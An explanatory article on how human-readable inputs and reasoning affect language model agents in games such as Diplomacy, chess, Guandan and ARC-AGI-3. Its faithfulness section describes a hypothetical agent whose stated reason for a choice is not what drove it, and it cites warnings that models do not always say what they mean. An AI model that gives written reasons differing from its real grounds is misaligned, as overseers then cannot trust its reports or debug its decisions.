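# Human legibility of language model agents' inputs and reasoning in games and decision tasks

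## What the agent reads, what it writes, and what it means for a person to understand it

A language model agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly to choose actions in a task, such as moves in a board game or routes through a road network. The model takes in text and produces text. It keeps no record of the game between calls on its own, so each input must include all the information about the position that the model needs. The software, which developers call the harness, builds this input, keeps the history and carries out the actions the model picks. The context is everything the model receives when it chooses an action, including the rules, the current state, past moves and any notes. The state representation is the form in which the harness writes the current situation and past play into the context.

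Since the input is text, a person can try to read it too. Some developers of these agents believe that a person playing the same task should be able to understand both the input and the reasoning the model writes.

### One turn of play

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of negotiation set in Europe in 1901. Each player runs one power, such as France or Turkey, and uses armies and fleets to capture territories called supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins. In the "full-press" form of the game, players exchange public and private messages before they move. They then all submit orders at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harness that lets ordinary chat models play full-press Diplomacy without special training.

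Each turn begins in a game engine, a program that stores where each unit stands and who controls each supply centre. The harness reads this data, computes shortest paths across the map for every unit, and writes the results as text. It uses different connections for armies and fleets because armies cannot cross water. The text for an Italian army in Venice lists the neighbouring territories, the Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste with the path to it, and the closest supply centres that Italy does not hold. The harness also adds the power's current goals, its relationship to each rival on a scale from enemy to ally, earlier orders and their outcomes, the legal moves, and recent entries from a private diary that the model keeps.

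The harness calls the model several times within the turn. It asks for messages to the other powers, then a summary of the negotiations, then orders. The summary prompt tells the model that it won't see the full log of the talks when it decides on its orders, so an agreement left out of the summary may be lost. When asked for orders, the model writes its reasoning and then its moves, using the game's own notation ("A Par-Pic" sends the army in Paris to Picardy) and a fixed format that a program can parse. The text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer or action, is its chain of thought.

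The harness then extracts the orders. If the model takes longer than 30 seconds or returns a malformed or illegal response, the harness retries before using a default, which for a unit on the board means staying put. The engine resolves all seven sets of orders together and updates the position, and the harness starts writing the next context.

*A Survey on Game Playing Agents and Large Models* (2024) divides this cycle into perception, inference and action. In Diplomacy, the harness handles much of the perception, and mistakes at that stage are hard for the model to correct. According to the survey, early agents that turned a whole visual scene into text tended to lose information they needed to navigate.

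Simpler games run on the same cycle. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents play a route-choice game for 40 rounds. In each round, every agent drives from point O to point D through either L or R. Each route has a fixed cost of 210 points plus 10 points for each driver on it, and an agent's payoff is 400 minus its cost. When the drivers split nine and nine, each has a cost of 300 and nobody gains by switching. A second version of the game adds a free link from L to R, which lets a driver take the two segments whose cost depends on traffic and avoid both fixed costs. If one driver tries the link while the others stay split, that driver's cost is only 190. Once all 18 use it, each has a cost of 360, and a driver who goes back to an old route has a cost of 390. The extra road leaves everybody worse off, an effect known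 as Braess's paradox. Because the correct play is simple to state, the game suits experiments that vary only how the harness writes down the history.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player receives no instructions or stated objective, and must find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no words, numerals or familiar symbols. Each position is a grid of coloured cells, at most 64 by 64, and a move is a key press, an undo or the selection of a cell. ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies that software playing the game receives the grid as integers from 0 to 15, each standing for a colour. The foundation scores a level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the player used and squaring the result, so an agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 1%.

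For its official leaderboard, the foundation tells every model, in the same few sentences, that it is playing a game and should win, that the last action in its reply will take effect, and that it will get its whole reply back next turn. The foundation describes this as testing without a harness, meaning without software that contains strategies or tools prepared for these games. The code that passes the grid to the model and returns its earlier replies is still a minimal harness in the wider sense.

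### The principle

In 2025 Sam Paech, a researcher on the Diplomacy project, asked his colleagues, "Could you play the game given this context?" Duffy (2025) recalls in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* that the answer was obviously no, and that the team then rebuilt its sprawling lists of game data as plain text. The question sums up the principle well, and a developer can easily check whether a context meets it by printing the context out and trying to play from it.

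Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave developers a narrower version of the same advice. Many agents act through tools, which are functions that the model can ask the harness to run, such as a search of customer records. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) argues that if a human engineer cannot say for certain which tool fits a situation, nobody should expect an agent to do better. Taken strictly, this means a model can perform well only with material that a human can understand. That is a strong claim, because models may well cope with some material that human readers cannot, such as a grid of four thousand integers. The advice can still help developers find badly designed sets of tools, even if it does not hold in every case.

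Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, spelling out what an insider would leave unsaid, such as unusual query formats, specialised terms and how one resource relates to another. An input that expects a user's ID should be named "user_id", since "user" could mean several things. Tools should return names in preference to long technical identifiers, and error messages should explain what to correct. Anthropic adds, from its own development work, that the tools its agents handle best have also turned out to be surprisingly intuitive for people. Unlike Paech, who started from what a person could use, Anthropic started from what worked for agents and then noticed that people could follow it.

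Anthropic reports that Claude retrieved information more precisely when meaningful names replaced random strings of letters and digits, and that even numbering from zero helped. The number 3 has no more meaning for a person than a random string, which makes it harder to credit the gains to human readability. Part of the benefit may come from the number being shorter and easier to copy.

When a tool returns an entire address book, the model has to read every entry, whereas a person would turn to the right page. Anthropic therefore asks developers to find the smallest set of "high-signal" tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) that will produce the behaviour they want. This is in tension with the advice about the new colleague, who needs a lot explained.

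### Legibility, sufficiency and faithfulness

A person might answer "no" to Paech's question because the text is unreadable, or because it reads easily but lacks something the player needs. Legibility is the degree to which a person who knows the task can understand a text well enough to act on it or follow it. Sufficiency is whether the context contains the information needed to choose well, regardless of how the harness presents it.

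An agent's context can be legible but insufficient for a good decision, as an invented card game shows. The pack has twenty cards, four each of the numbers 1 to 5. One card lies face up, and the player may bet a point at even odds that the next card will be higher. Used cards go to a discard pile. The agent's context explains the pack and the bet, and ends with "The card showing is a 2. Bet or pass." Anyone can read that, and a sensible reader would bet, because 12 of the other 19 cards are higher than 2. But if the discard pile already holds all the 4s and 5s and two of the 3s, only two of the nine remaining cards are higher, and the player should pass. The context is insufficient because the harness left out the discard pile.

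A harness could also fail in the opposite way, by giving all the information in a form that is hard for a person to read. For example, it could number the cards from 0 to 19 and send the discard pile as ten of those numbers, with a formula for converting each into a face value. A person would need pencil and paper to work out the face values.

Faithfulness is whether the reasons a model writes are the ones that produced its action. Suppose the harness now lists the discard pile in plain words, and the agent replies, "Only two of the nine remaining cards beat a 2, so I pass." The sentence is clear and the arithmetic is right. The developer then changes only the order of the two options, so that the prompt ends "Pass or bet", and finds over many repetitions that the agent now bets. The card count is the same in both versions, so it cannot by itself have determined the choice. The agent described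 the game correctly but did not accurately explain why it passed, and the developer could not have discovered this by reading the reply carefully.

Anthropic similarly warns developers that models "don't always say what they mean", and recommends reading the raw transcripts, including every tool call and response, alongside the model's own account. It presents this advice as practical experience and cites no experiment.

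In ARC-AGI-3, the designers withhold the rules on purpose, so no context could be sufficient on the opening turn in the way a Diplomacy context can. Sufficiency instead depends on whether the harness keeps what the agent has found out so far in the context.

### Three claims that the principle runs together

People who ask for readable input usually expect that the agent will play better, and that they will be able to explain and debug its decisions and compare its results with a person's. Any one of these benefits could hold without the others, and each needs different evidence.

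To test whether legible text improves play, an experimenter would have to keep the model, the task and the information fixed, change only the wording and layout, and measure the moves. The experimenter would also have to check that people can play from each version, or "legible" could come to mean whatever improved the model's play. Real rewrites rarely keep the information fixed. When the Diplomacy harness computes the path from Venice to Trieste, it makes the position easier to read but also works out something the player would otherwise have to. There is some reason to expect text that suits people to suit models too, since models learn largely from what people have written. But models also learn from a great deal of code and structured data, and Anthropic observes that they tend to do best with formats that match their training data and that none of XML, JSON and Markdown suits every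 task. If a model played equally well from a format few people can read, that would be evidence against the claim that legibility improves play.

Legibility could improve explanation and debugging even if the agent played no better. To test this, an experimenter could plant a known fault in the harness, such as the missing discard pile, give some developers a readable record and others the raw data, and compare how many find the fault and how long they take. Another test would be to ask them to predict the agent's next move from the record. A readable context is useful here whatever the model says about itself, because it shows what information the model was given. A readable chain of thought is weaker evidence, because it explains a decision only as far as it faithfully reflects how the model reached it. This limits what Goodyear and colleagues can learn by asking their agents to think step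 by step, which they do partly to observe the reasoning in natural language. The record can also be incomplete. One harness in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* preserves opaque state between requests, meaning information that the developer running the agent cannot read.

To compare agents with people, researchers need to give both the same information, instructions and available actions, in a text both can read. They also have to check that any remaining differences in format do not explain the gap between the two, for instance by having people play from the model's version of the game. Goodyear and colleagues adapted their instructions from the script that human participants read in a 2009 study of the same route-choice game by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues. They renamed the two middle points of the network, originally A and B, because models are biased towards some answer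 labels. They also ran the two versions of the game separately, whereas each group of human participants had played both in succession.

Small adjustments like these may be harmless, but an experimenter has to argue for that case by case. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) strictly treats any change to the description of an ARC-AGI-3 game, or the omission of its images, as creating a different environment specification, even though the underlying task stays the same. By that standard, a rewrite that helps the agent can spoil a comparison with human players. An agent with a list of every legal move plays under different conditions from a person with a board and a rulebook, however easy the list is to read.

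## Rewriting a game's data so that a person could play from it

The first version of AI Diplomacy gave the models nearly everything the game engine stored. The team turned tables of every territory, unit and possible move into lists that grew longer each turn. Duffy recalls that the models could not handle them. Games froze partway through a move. The models formed no coherent strategy, and many of their seemingly random actions broke basic rules.

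After Paech asked whether a person could play from this text, the team replaced the lists with short summaries of who controlled what, which territories connected, and which moves mattered that turn. They then asked what else people think about when they play, and so added scores for how each power regards the others, a private diary, and a summary of what happened each turn. Duffy credits the rewrite with turning a barely working demo into something 50,000 people watched live.

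Duffy's account is first-hand, but it is weak evidence that the rewrite caused the improvement. The rewrite removed some information, rearranged the rest and added material that was not in the engine, and the improvement could have come from any of these changes. Duffy describes no run in which the same model played the same positions from both versions. His follow-up essay for Every, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, also mentions "thorny technical problems" that the team had to solve early on, so some of the frozen games may have had nothing to do with the wording.

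### The rebuilt context

The Diplomacy board has 75 provinces, 34 of them with supply centres. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a unit can hold its place, move to an adjacent province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Every unit has a strength of 1 and each valid support adds 1, so taking a defended province usually requires two units working together. A support order must name the exact move it supports. For example, "A SMY S F SEV - ARM" orders the army in Smyrna to support the fleet in Sevastopol as it moves to Armenia, and the support has no effect if the fleet goes anywhere else.

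The context that Duffy and colleagues print in their appendix opens with the power's name, the current phase and the year the game ends. It then lists the power's home centres, with a note that a player can build new units only in those centres, and only when they are empty. A newcomer would need that note, since they couldn't infer the rule from the position. The rest covers past orders, the current position, the legal orders, the round's messages and the model's own notes.

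A reader who already knows the game needs less of this. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned (trained further) to play Diplomacy without negotiation. Its prompt lists each power's armies, fleets and unoccupied centres in something close to English, with a note that any attribute of an area is omitted if it has its default value. The list gives the units' positions but not which areas border each other. A person with a map could play from it, and a model trained on the game can learn the map. The AI Diplomacy harness has to work with models that have had no such training, so it writes out the connections.

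Duffy and colleagues include the list of legal orders to reduce replies that the harness cannot parse. The list covers each unit's moves and the support that a player's own units can give one another. It leaves out support for other powers' units, a significant omission in a game about alliances. The model is instructed to work those orders out by checking which units stand next to its own.

The model sets its relationship scores after each round of negotiation, from -2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally. These scores appear in the same context as the unit locations, but they are the model's opinions. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other power did, while Llama 4 Maverick rated about 40% of its own higher. Most models also marked more rivals as enemies as they gained centres, while the rivals' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. A developer who reads "Friendly"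 in a context therefore learns how the model sees a neighbour, but little about what the neighbour will do.

The diary holds the model's goals and its reflections on past moves and talks, and the harness uses the diaries to summarise each turn. At the end of a negotiation, the model must also record which agreed moves it intends to carry out, so researchers can check its promises against its orders.

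### An army in Venice

The harness writes an entry like Venice's (VEN) for every territory where the player has a unit. In Duffy and colleagues' example, Austria has units in Trieste (TRI) and Vienna (VIE), and "SC" stands for supply centre.

| Part of the entry | What the reader would otherwise have to do |
|---|---|
| "Territory VEN (COAST) (SC)" | Look at a map to see whether fleets can enter Venice, and check whether it counts towards the 18 centres needed to win |
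| "Held by Italy (You)" | Find Venice in the table of owners and remember which power one is playing |
| "Units present: A VEN (ITALY)" | Search the list of all units for one in Venice |
| The neighbours Tyrolia (TYR) and Trieste, each with its terrain and owner | Find the borders, then look up each neighbour in two other tables |
| A remark that the Austrian fleet in Trieste "can support or contest moves" | Notice the fleet and apply the support rule to it |
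| The nearest foreign units, in Trieste and Vienna, each with a path | Count the steps to every foreign unit on the board and pick out the closest |
| The nearest centres that Italy does not hold, each with a path | Strike Italy's own centres from the list of 34 and measure the distance to the rest |

In the top rows, the harness only gathers facts that the engine stores in separate places. Further down, it calculates distances and then selects which results to show.

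A person who knows Diplomacy can also see that parts of this entry are wrong. Tyrolia has no supply centre on the standard map, but the entry lists it as one of the nearest for Italy to take. Tyrolia also borders Vienna, so the army could get there in two moves, but the entry gives a three-step path through Bohemia. Several of Venice's neighbours, including Rome, are missing. Duffy and colleagues dropped the Vienna line from the version they published at a conference in 2026, but kept Tyrolia as a target. They may have simplified the entry by hand for the illustration, so these errors do not prove that the harness makes the same ones in play. Readable text is useful here because a Diplomacy player could catch the errors in seconds, while they would be much harder to see in a table of numbered provinces.

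The wording may have contributed. The entry lists Tyrolia as "SC Control: None", which could mean that nobody owns its centre or that it has no centre.

A fuller entry in the appendix, for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, has a subtler problem. It lists a Turkish army in Smyrna as three steps away, through the Black Sea and Constantinople, which is the route the Russian fleet would have to sail. The army could reach Sevastopol in two moves, through Armenia, which borders both provinces. The entry itself implies that the army can enter Armenia, because it lists the army as able to support a move there, and under the rules a unit can only support a move into a province it could enter itself. The path correctly measures how soon the fleet can reach the army, but a defender who takes it as how soon the army can reach Sevastopol will expect one more turn to respond than there is.

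This entry also lists the possible moves, each with the units that could support it. Most of the units that could support moves to Armenia and the Black Sea are Turkish, so Russia would have to negotiate for their help. The support lines don't say who owns each unit, so a reader has to check earlier in the entry.

### Replaying one phase

Comparing prompts by playing whole games is expensive, because results vary so much between games. Duffy and colleagues developed a cheaper method called Critical State Analysis. They save a game at an important phase, change something in the prompt, and replay that phase 30 to 120 times. This uses about an eightieth of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games to 1930, and an experiment with 120 replays costs less than $10. Every replay starts from the same position, so neither prompt can benefit from an easier game. However, the method only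 measures what happens in that phase.

The team used these replays to find out how to make more orders succeed. Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, played all seven powers, since it made a lot of errors and had plenty of room to improve. Three changes helped:

- The long description of each unit already included its legal moves. Adding a short list that repeated them raised the share of orders that succeeded.
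- An explanation of support orders, with 12 examples, also raised it. Support orders themselves hardly improved, and most of the gain came from ordinary moves.
- Leaving the order history out of the prompt produced a clear improvement. The team tried this because models tended to be swayed by the orders from earlier rounds.

Combining all three changes worked best. Duffy and colleagues report that each change significantly improved on the baseline, but they show the effects in a chart and do not state the size of each gain or the number of replays behind each prompt in the text. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size.

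Two of the three changes make the prompt longer, so length alone cannot explain why orders fail. Orders succeeded less often as the prompt held more information, but the prompt grows because the player has more units, which also means more orders to coordinate. Most models gave invalid orders more often when they had more units, but the rate barely rose for OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro.

The repeated list bears most directly on legibility because it adds no information. A small model used the same moves better when it also had them in compact form, which suggests that presentation matters even when the information doesn't change. Whether the model benefited for the same reason a person would is less clear. The list may have helped because it was short, because it came after the longer text, or because it was a repeat. Repeating the moves also fits poorly with the follow-up essay's advice to give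 models everything they need "and nothing more".

Leaving out the order history is even odder from a human point of view, since most players would want to see who moved against whom last turn. Replaying a single phase rewards orders that work immediately, so it cannot show whether an agent without this history would misjudge its neighbours over a whole game. It also cannot show whether a summary, like those used in harnesses for other games, would work better than including the full history or none of it.

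"Order success" is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because a legal move can fail when another player blocks it. Devstral-Small played every power in these tests, so if all seven players received the changed prompt, each player's opponents also behaved differently. Some of the extra successful moves could come from units blocking each other less often.

### Telling the models to attack

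The project's best-known figures concern getting models to attack. The models kept ordering their units to hold, which captures no territory, so Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three steps.

The first rewrite listed priorities, with support for a player's own attacks ranked above support for allies. Hold orders from Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, fell from 58.9% to 45.8%. The second included a warning that "nearly every hold is a wasted turn" and the argument that even a failed attack forces an enemy to defend. Holds fell to 40.8%. The third included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards", and required the model to state how many centres it would capture, with zero not allowed. Holds fell to 24.1% and moves rose to 66.1%.

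Devstral-Small, playing France, won 9 out of 10 games with the third set of instructions and 3 out of 10 with the baseline. It also captured nearly twice as many centres with the third set. Ten games per prompt is a small sample, but the difference in wins is unlikely to be luck (two-sided Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.02).

These results are good evidence that instructions change how small models play, but they are not evidence that a more readable board helps, because the rewrites added strategic advice without describing the position more clearly. The third version also included more examples of support orders, and Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded 18% more often with it, so the change went beyond tone. Duffy and colleagues discuss both the representation and the instructions as "context engineering", so a reader could easily credit the readable board with wins that followed from the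 advice.

The advice that holds never win was also easy to read but partly untrue. Holding is sometimes the right order in Diplomacy, for example when a unit guards a centre that a neighbour is about to attack. A person would probably take the advice as encouragement, but a model may take it more literally, however easy it is to read.

To compare models, the team went back to simpler baseline prompts to avoid biasing the play, though these prompts still included instructions to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, with three rounds of negotiation per phase and no play past the year 1925. The cost ranged from $15 for Mistral-Small to $250 for o3. A small model can finish a full game for about $1.

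The engine still rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders as invalid. That is high for players with a list of legal orders in their context, and a careful person copying from the list would surely do better. Some of the errors may involve support for other powers' units, which the list leaves out. But the rate suggests that a model won't necessarily use information correctly, even if a person can read it.

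### How much of the thinking the harness does

Someone sitting at a Diplomacy board can see that Trieste is next to Venice and has an Austrian fleet in it. A model given only a list of units has to reconstruct this from memory or from the rest of the text. The harness's borders and paths make up for the missing map in this respect, so it seems reasonable to count them as part of making the position legible.

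But human players also have to count steps, notice threats and decide which centre to go for, and some are much better at it than others. The harness does some of this work when it picks out the nearest enemies and centres. One way to separate presenting the game from playing it is to ask whether two competent players could disagree about what the harness has added. They would agree on whether a move is legal and how many steps a route takes, but they could disagree about which foreign unit deserves attention, since the nearest one may belong to a reliable ally while a fleet further off is preparing to attack.

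Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, let a separate program make far more of the decision. Guandan is a Chinese card game in which two pairs of players race to get rid of their cards, and a single turn can offer more than 80 legal plays. Over about 1,900 turns, the language models often had more than 20 options, but they never chose one beyond the seventh on the list and strongly preferred the first five. Yim and colleagues took this as a sign that the models struggle with long lists, and added a separately trained program that scores every legal play and passes only the best few to the language model.

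The rest of that context is readable too. The language model first follows written rules to turn the game's numerical data into sentences, then plans from those sentences. A person could follow the whole decision, and would also be choosing from a shortlist that an expert had prepared.

Yim and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached a level comparable to Danzero+, a program built specifically for Guandan. With the shortlist in both cases, GPT-4 averaged -0.88 points against Danzero+ when prompted to consider what its opponents believed about its plans, and -2.97 with a plain planning prompt. A team can lose at most 4 points in a game. The difference is evidence about the effect of the prompts, but neither score isolates GPT-4's own skill, because the program that made the shortlist relied on what Danzero, a closely related system, had learned about the game. To find out what GPT-4 added, an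 experimenter would have to compare it with an agent that always plays the shortlist's top suggestion.

AI Diplomacy gives milder help, and gives the same kind to every model in its benchmark, so comparisons between those models are fairer than comparisons with human players or with agents in other harnesses. The help could still affect the gaps between the models' scores. A model's score is the years it survives plus the supply centres it holds, with a bonus for winning early. Average scores ranged from 29.4 for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to 41.2 for o3. Duffy and colleagues note that models differ less on this benchmark than on conventional language benchmarks, and suggest strategic reasoning may level off at relatively small model sizes.

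The harness is another possible explanation. It finds routes, lists legal moves and points out nearby units, which will help most where a model is worst at doing these things itself, so it would narrow the gap between weak and strong models. The finding that a 24-billion-parameter model can play a full game of Diplomacy therefore applies to the model used with this harness.

Duffy and colleagues consider the territory entries essential for coordinating several units, particularly for models that struggle with spatial reasoning. Their replay method could test this with little compute by comparing a prompt that includes the paths and nearby threats with one that gives only the borders and unit locations from which a player could work them out. They don't make this comparison in any of the three changes they report.

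## What people and models each need from the same board

Paech's question assumes that a text a person could play from is also a good text for a model. Chess is convenient for testing this because players and programmers have several established notations for a position, and a program can convert between them without losing information. Developers can use whichever notation they find easiest to read if a model plays equally well from all of them, but they will have to choose between readability and playing strength if it plays better from one that people find hard to read.

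### One position in three forms

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compares formats using the position below. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and dots are empty squares. "N" stands for a knight, because "K" is the king. Rows run from 8 at the top to 1 at the bottom, and columns from a on the left to h on the right. The paper's version prints these labels beside the board.

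```
r . . q . . k .
n p p . . . p .
p . . . b N . p
. . . . p . . Q
. . . . P . . .
. . . P . . . .
P P P . . . P P
R . . . . R K .
```

It is Black's turn. A chess player sees almost at once that the white knight on f6 is checking the king on g8.

Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, puts the same position on one line:

`r2q2k1/npp3p1/p3bN1p/4p2Q/4P3/3P4/PPP3PP/R4RK1 b - - 0 16`

Slashes separate the rows, starting from the eighth, and each digit counts a run of empty squares. The "b" means Black is to move. The dashes mean neither side can castle and no en passant capture (a special pawn capture) is available. The last two numbers count the half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the moves in the game. To find the knight, a reader must count along the third row past a pawn, three empty squares and a bishop. Few people would notice the check without setting up a board.

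The position can also be written as a sentence: "Black to move; White has a king on g1, a queen on h5, rooks on a1 and f1, a knight on f6 and pawns on a2, b2, c2, d3, e4, g2 and h2; Black has a king on g8, a queen on d8, a rook on a8, a bishop on e6, a knight on a7 and pawns on a6, b7, c7, e5, g7 and h6." With a few words added about castling, en passant and the move counts, the sentence contains everything in the FEN. The reader can see the knight's square directly but still has to work out that f6 is a knight's jump from g8.

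Before a model receives any of these, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Strings that are common in ordinary text tend to get their own token, so the cuts don't follow the squares of a chessboard. In the FEN above, the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, an open model family, turns White's pawns on a2, b2 and c2 into the single token "PPP", and the rook and king on the bottom row into "RK". It also joins some slashes to the piece that follows, so the token "/n" combines the end of a row with a knight. Other tokens stand for a single piece or four empty squares.

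Spaces between the characters separate the pieces, but then an empty run such as " 2" takes two tokens while " p" takes one. The drawn board looks regular but has a similar fault that a person can't see. In the Qwen and Llama tokenizers that Dionisopoulos and colleagues checked, a dot at the end of a row merges with the line break but a pawn does not, so row 6 above is one token longer than row 7. They discovered this late in training and recommend adding a space before each line break.

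It is less clear how much this matters for play. An unmodified Qwen2.5 model scored similarly with FEN, spaced FEN and the drawn board. The team chose the drawn board after reviewing the results qualitatively.

### How the format affects play

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. The model uses a tool to get the board, can request a list of legal moves, and is not shown earlier moves. By default, the board uses Unicode chess symbols, small pictures of the pieces that most people would find easiest to read. The scores below are for 30 games per format, with a draw counting as half a win and both models at their low reasoning setting.

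| Board | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode chess symbols | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Letters and dots (ASCII) | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| FEN | 95.0% | 63.3% |

The order for o4-mini is the reverse of the one most people would choose. But FEN beat the letters and dots by only two points out of 30, which could easily be luck. The six-and-a-half-point gap between FEN and the chess symbols deserves more weight. Grok 3 Mini's scores differ by half a point, so whatever helped o4-mini does not help every model.

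These scores also depend on how well a model follows the procedure, as well as how well it reads the board. A model loses the game if it makes three invalid attempts at a step or goes ten steps without moving. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the tool that lists legal moves, o4-mini's score rose to 86.7%, even though it had less information. When they put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt and left it only the tool for moving, it scored 96.7%. Simplifying the procedure helped o4-mini about as much as changing the board format did, and some of the benefit of FEN may have come from fewer failed steps.

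In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better moves, and compared prompts containing a FEN, a PGN (a record of every move since the start of the game), or both. Most players would find the PGN much harder to use, because they would have to replay the game to know where the pieces stand. The models did about equally well with all three prompts.

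This could mean that the format doesn't matter to models, but a model that picks from the list of legal moves and hardly uses the board would also score the same in any format. Two other results fit this second explanation. Hwang and colleagues also gave six untrained versions of these models a FEN and up to five moves and asked for the FEN of the resulting position, and none of them got any right. When the prompt left out the list of legal moves, the models learned nothing meaningful from the training.

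The notation for moves did make a difference. The models learned with standard algebraic notation, which players use, and did much worse with UCI, which chess programs use. When Black's queen takes the knight, the move is "Qxf6" in algebraic notation and "d8f6" in UCI. Hwang and colleagues suspect that models have seen far more algebraic notation in their original training data. But algebraic notation also marks check with "+" and checkmate with "#", which UCI doesn't. These marks appear in the list of legal moves in the prompts shown in the paper, so the list can reveal the answer to a puzzle that ends in mate.

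Dionisopoulos and colleagues chose UCI because they expected the finer rules of algebraic notation to cause errors. After training on about 120 million tokens of chess data, followed by reinforcement learning, their 7-billion-parameter model beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b on several chess tests. Evidently a model can learn an unfamiliar notation through training. A developer who calls an existing model through an API usually can't train it this way, and has to use notations the model already handles.

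Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate 500 positions twice, once from the FEN and once from a description like the sentence above. GPT-5.1's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for 97.4% of the positions, and Grok 4.1 Fast's for 54.2%. The researchers ran each input once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. The agreement may also overstate how consistently the models read the two formats. The positions come from the first 8 to 20 half-moves of real games, when the sides are usually about level, so a model could score well by calling every position roughly equal.

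The models had much more trouble with unusual positions. The same team took positions without pawns and rotated the board by 180 degrees, which leaves their value unchanged. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. In 818 answers, a model rejected a rotated position by wrongly claiming that one side had more than one king. The models also rejected some of the original positions, which were unusual too, but far fewer. FEN is exact, but these models seem to read it less reliably when it doesn't look like the strings they have seen before, so a good score on ordinary games is weak evidence that a model can read the format in general.

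Models also misread boards drawn as maps. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned 118 arcade-style games into maps made of letters and symbols. Models confused rows with columns and mistook distant objects for adjacent ones. Adding coordinates such as "row=3, col=4" raised GPT-4o-mini's win rate from 0% to 8% in one game and from 0% to 4% in another, but left it at zero in four more. Li and colleagues credit the coordinates with improving the models' understanding, but with 25 runs per game, neither gain is statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini is also poorly suited to this test because it loses nearly every game whatever the prompt contains. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, won 96% of its runs in one of the same games.

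Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, wrote every cell of the grid as a word, such as "wall", "floor" or "exit", and asked small Qwen3 models for the coordinates of their own character. The models did badly, and the smallest failed entirely. A person might also fail without an explanation, because the word for the player's own square is "nokey", meaning a character who has not picked up the key.

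### Changing the names and keeping the rules

The formats in most of these comparisons differ in how much they leave the reader to work out. Replacing only the names, while keeping every rule and fact, separates legibility from sufficiency more cleanly. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, did this with 35 games written in a formal language that states each game's rules as logic. For example, "(location pacman 5 3)" records that Pac-Man is at column 5, row 3. They replaced the names with numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2"), unrelated dictionary words ("chair", "forest"), or random strings of five to eight characters, without changing how the games worked.

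In this test, the models received the rules and a sequence of five moves, and had to write out the resulting position without choosing any moves themselves. The table shows how often they got the position completely right.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
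| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least with random strings, but GPT-OSS 120B lost more than three quarters of its score in every version. The result supports both their argument that strong models can reason without familiar words and the claim that readable names help, since all four models did best with the original names. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro grew from 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten, which matters for an agent that plays long games.

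Meaningful names may help by letting a model recall things from outside the prompt. If a piece is called a rook, the model can remember how rooks move without working through the rule. People do this too, and it is part of what makes a text easy to follow, but it can also cause mistakes. In a game called *farmers*, the written rules don't remove a player's old goods when the player buys or grows a different kind. Both Gemini models assumed that the old goods disappeared, as common sense suggests, so they got the position wrong.

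The models made the most errors when the replacement names were dictionary words, perhaps because the ordinary meanings interfered. A person, by contrast, might well find "chair" easier to keep track of than a random string. The team didn't test people, so this is a guess, but it suggests that developers can't predict which of two bad formats a model will handle better by judging which is easier to read.

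### Interfaces built for models

In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues argued that language model agents are a new category of software user, with their own needs and abilities, and that developers should build interfaces for them. Their agent fixed bugs in real software projects. They varied its tools one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model.

The search tool results show that a tool can be familiar to people and still suit a model badly. Programmers often step through search results one at a time. With a search tool that worked this way, the agent solved 12.0% of the tasks, fewer than the 15.7% it solved with no special search tool. It tended to look at every match and used up its budget doing so. With a tool that listed all the matches briefly, it solved 18.0%. The agent used GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date, and a current model may well stop searching before it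 uses up its budget.

This is a reason not to copy human tools, but it only slightly weakens the case for legibility. A short list of matches is easy for a person to read. FEN is harder, but a chess player can learn it in a few minutes. Anthropic's experience with its own tools also supports this view. The needs of people and models conflict seriously only when the input is something people can't decode at all, such as a prompt made of learned number vectors.

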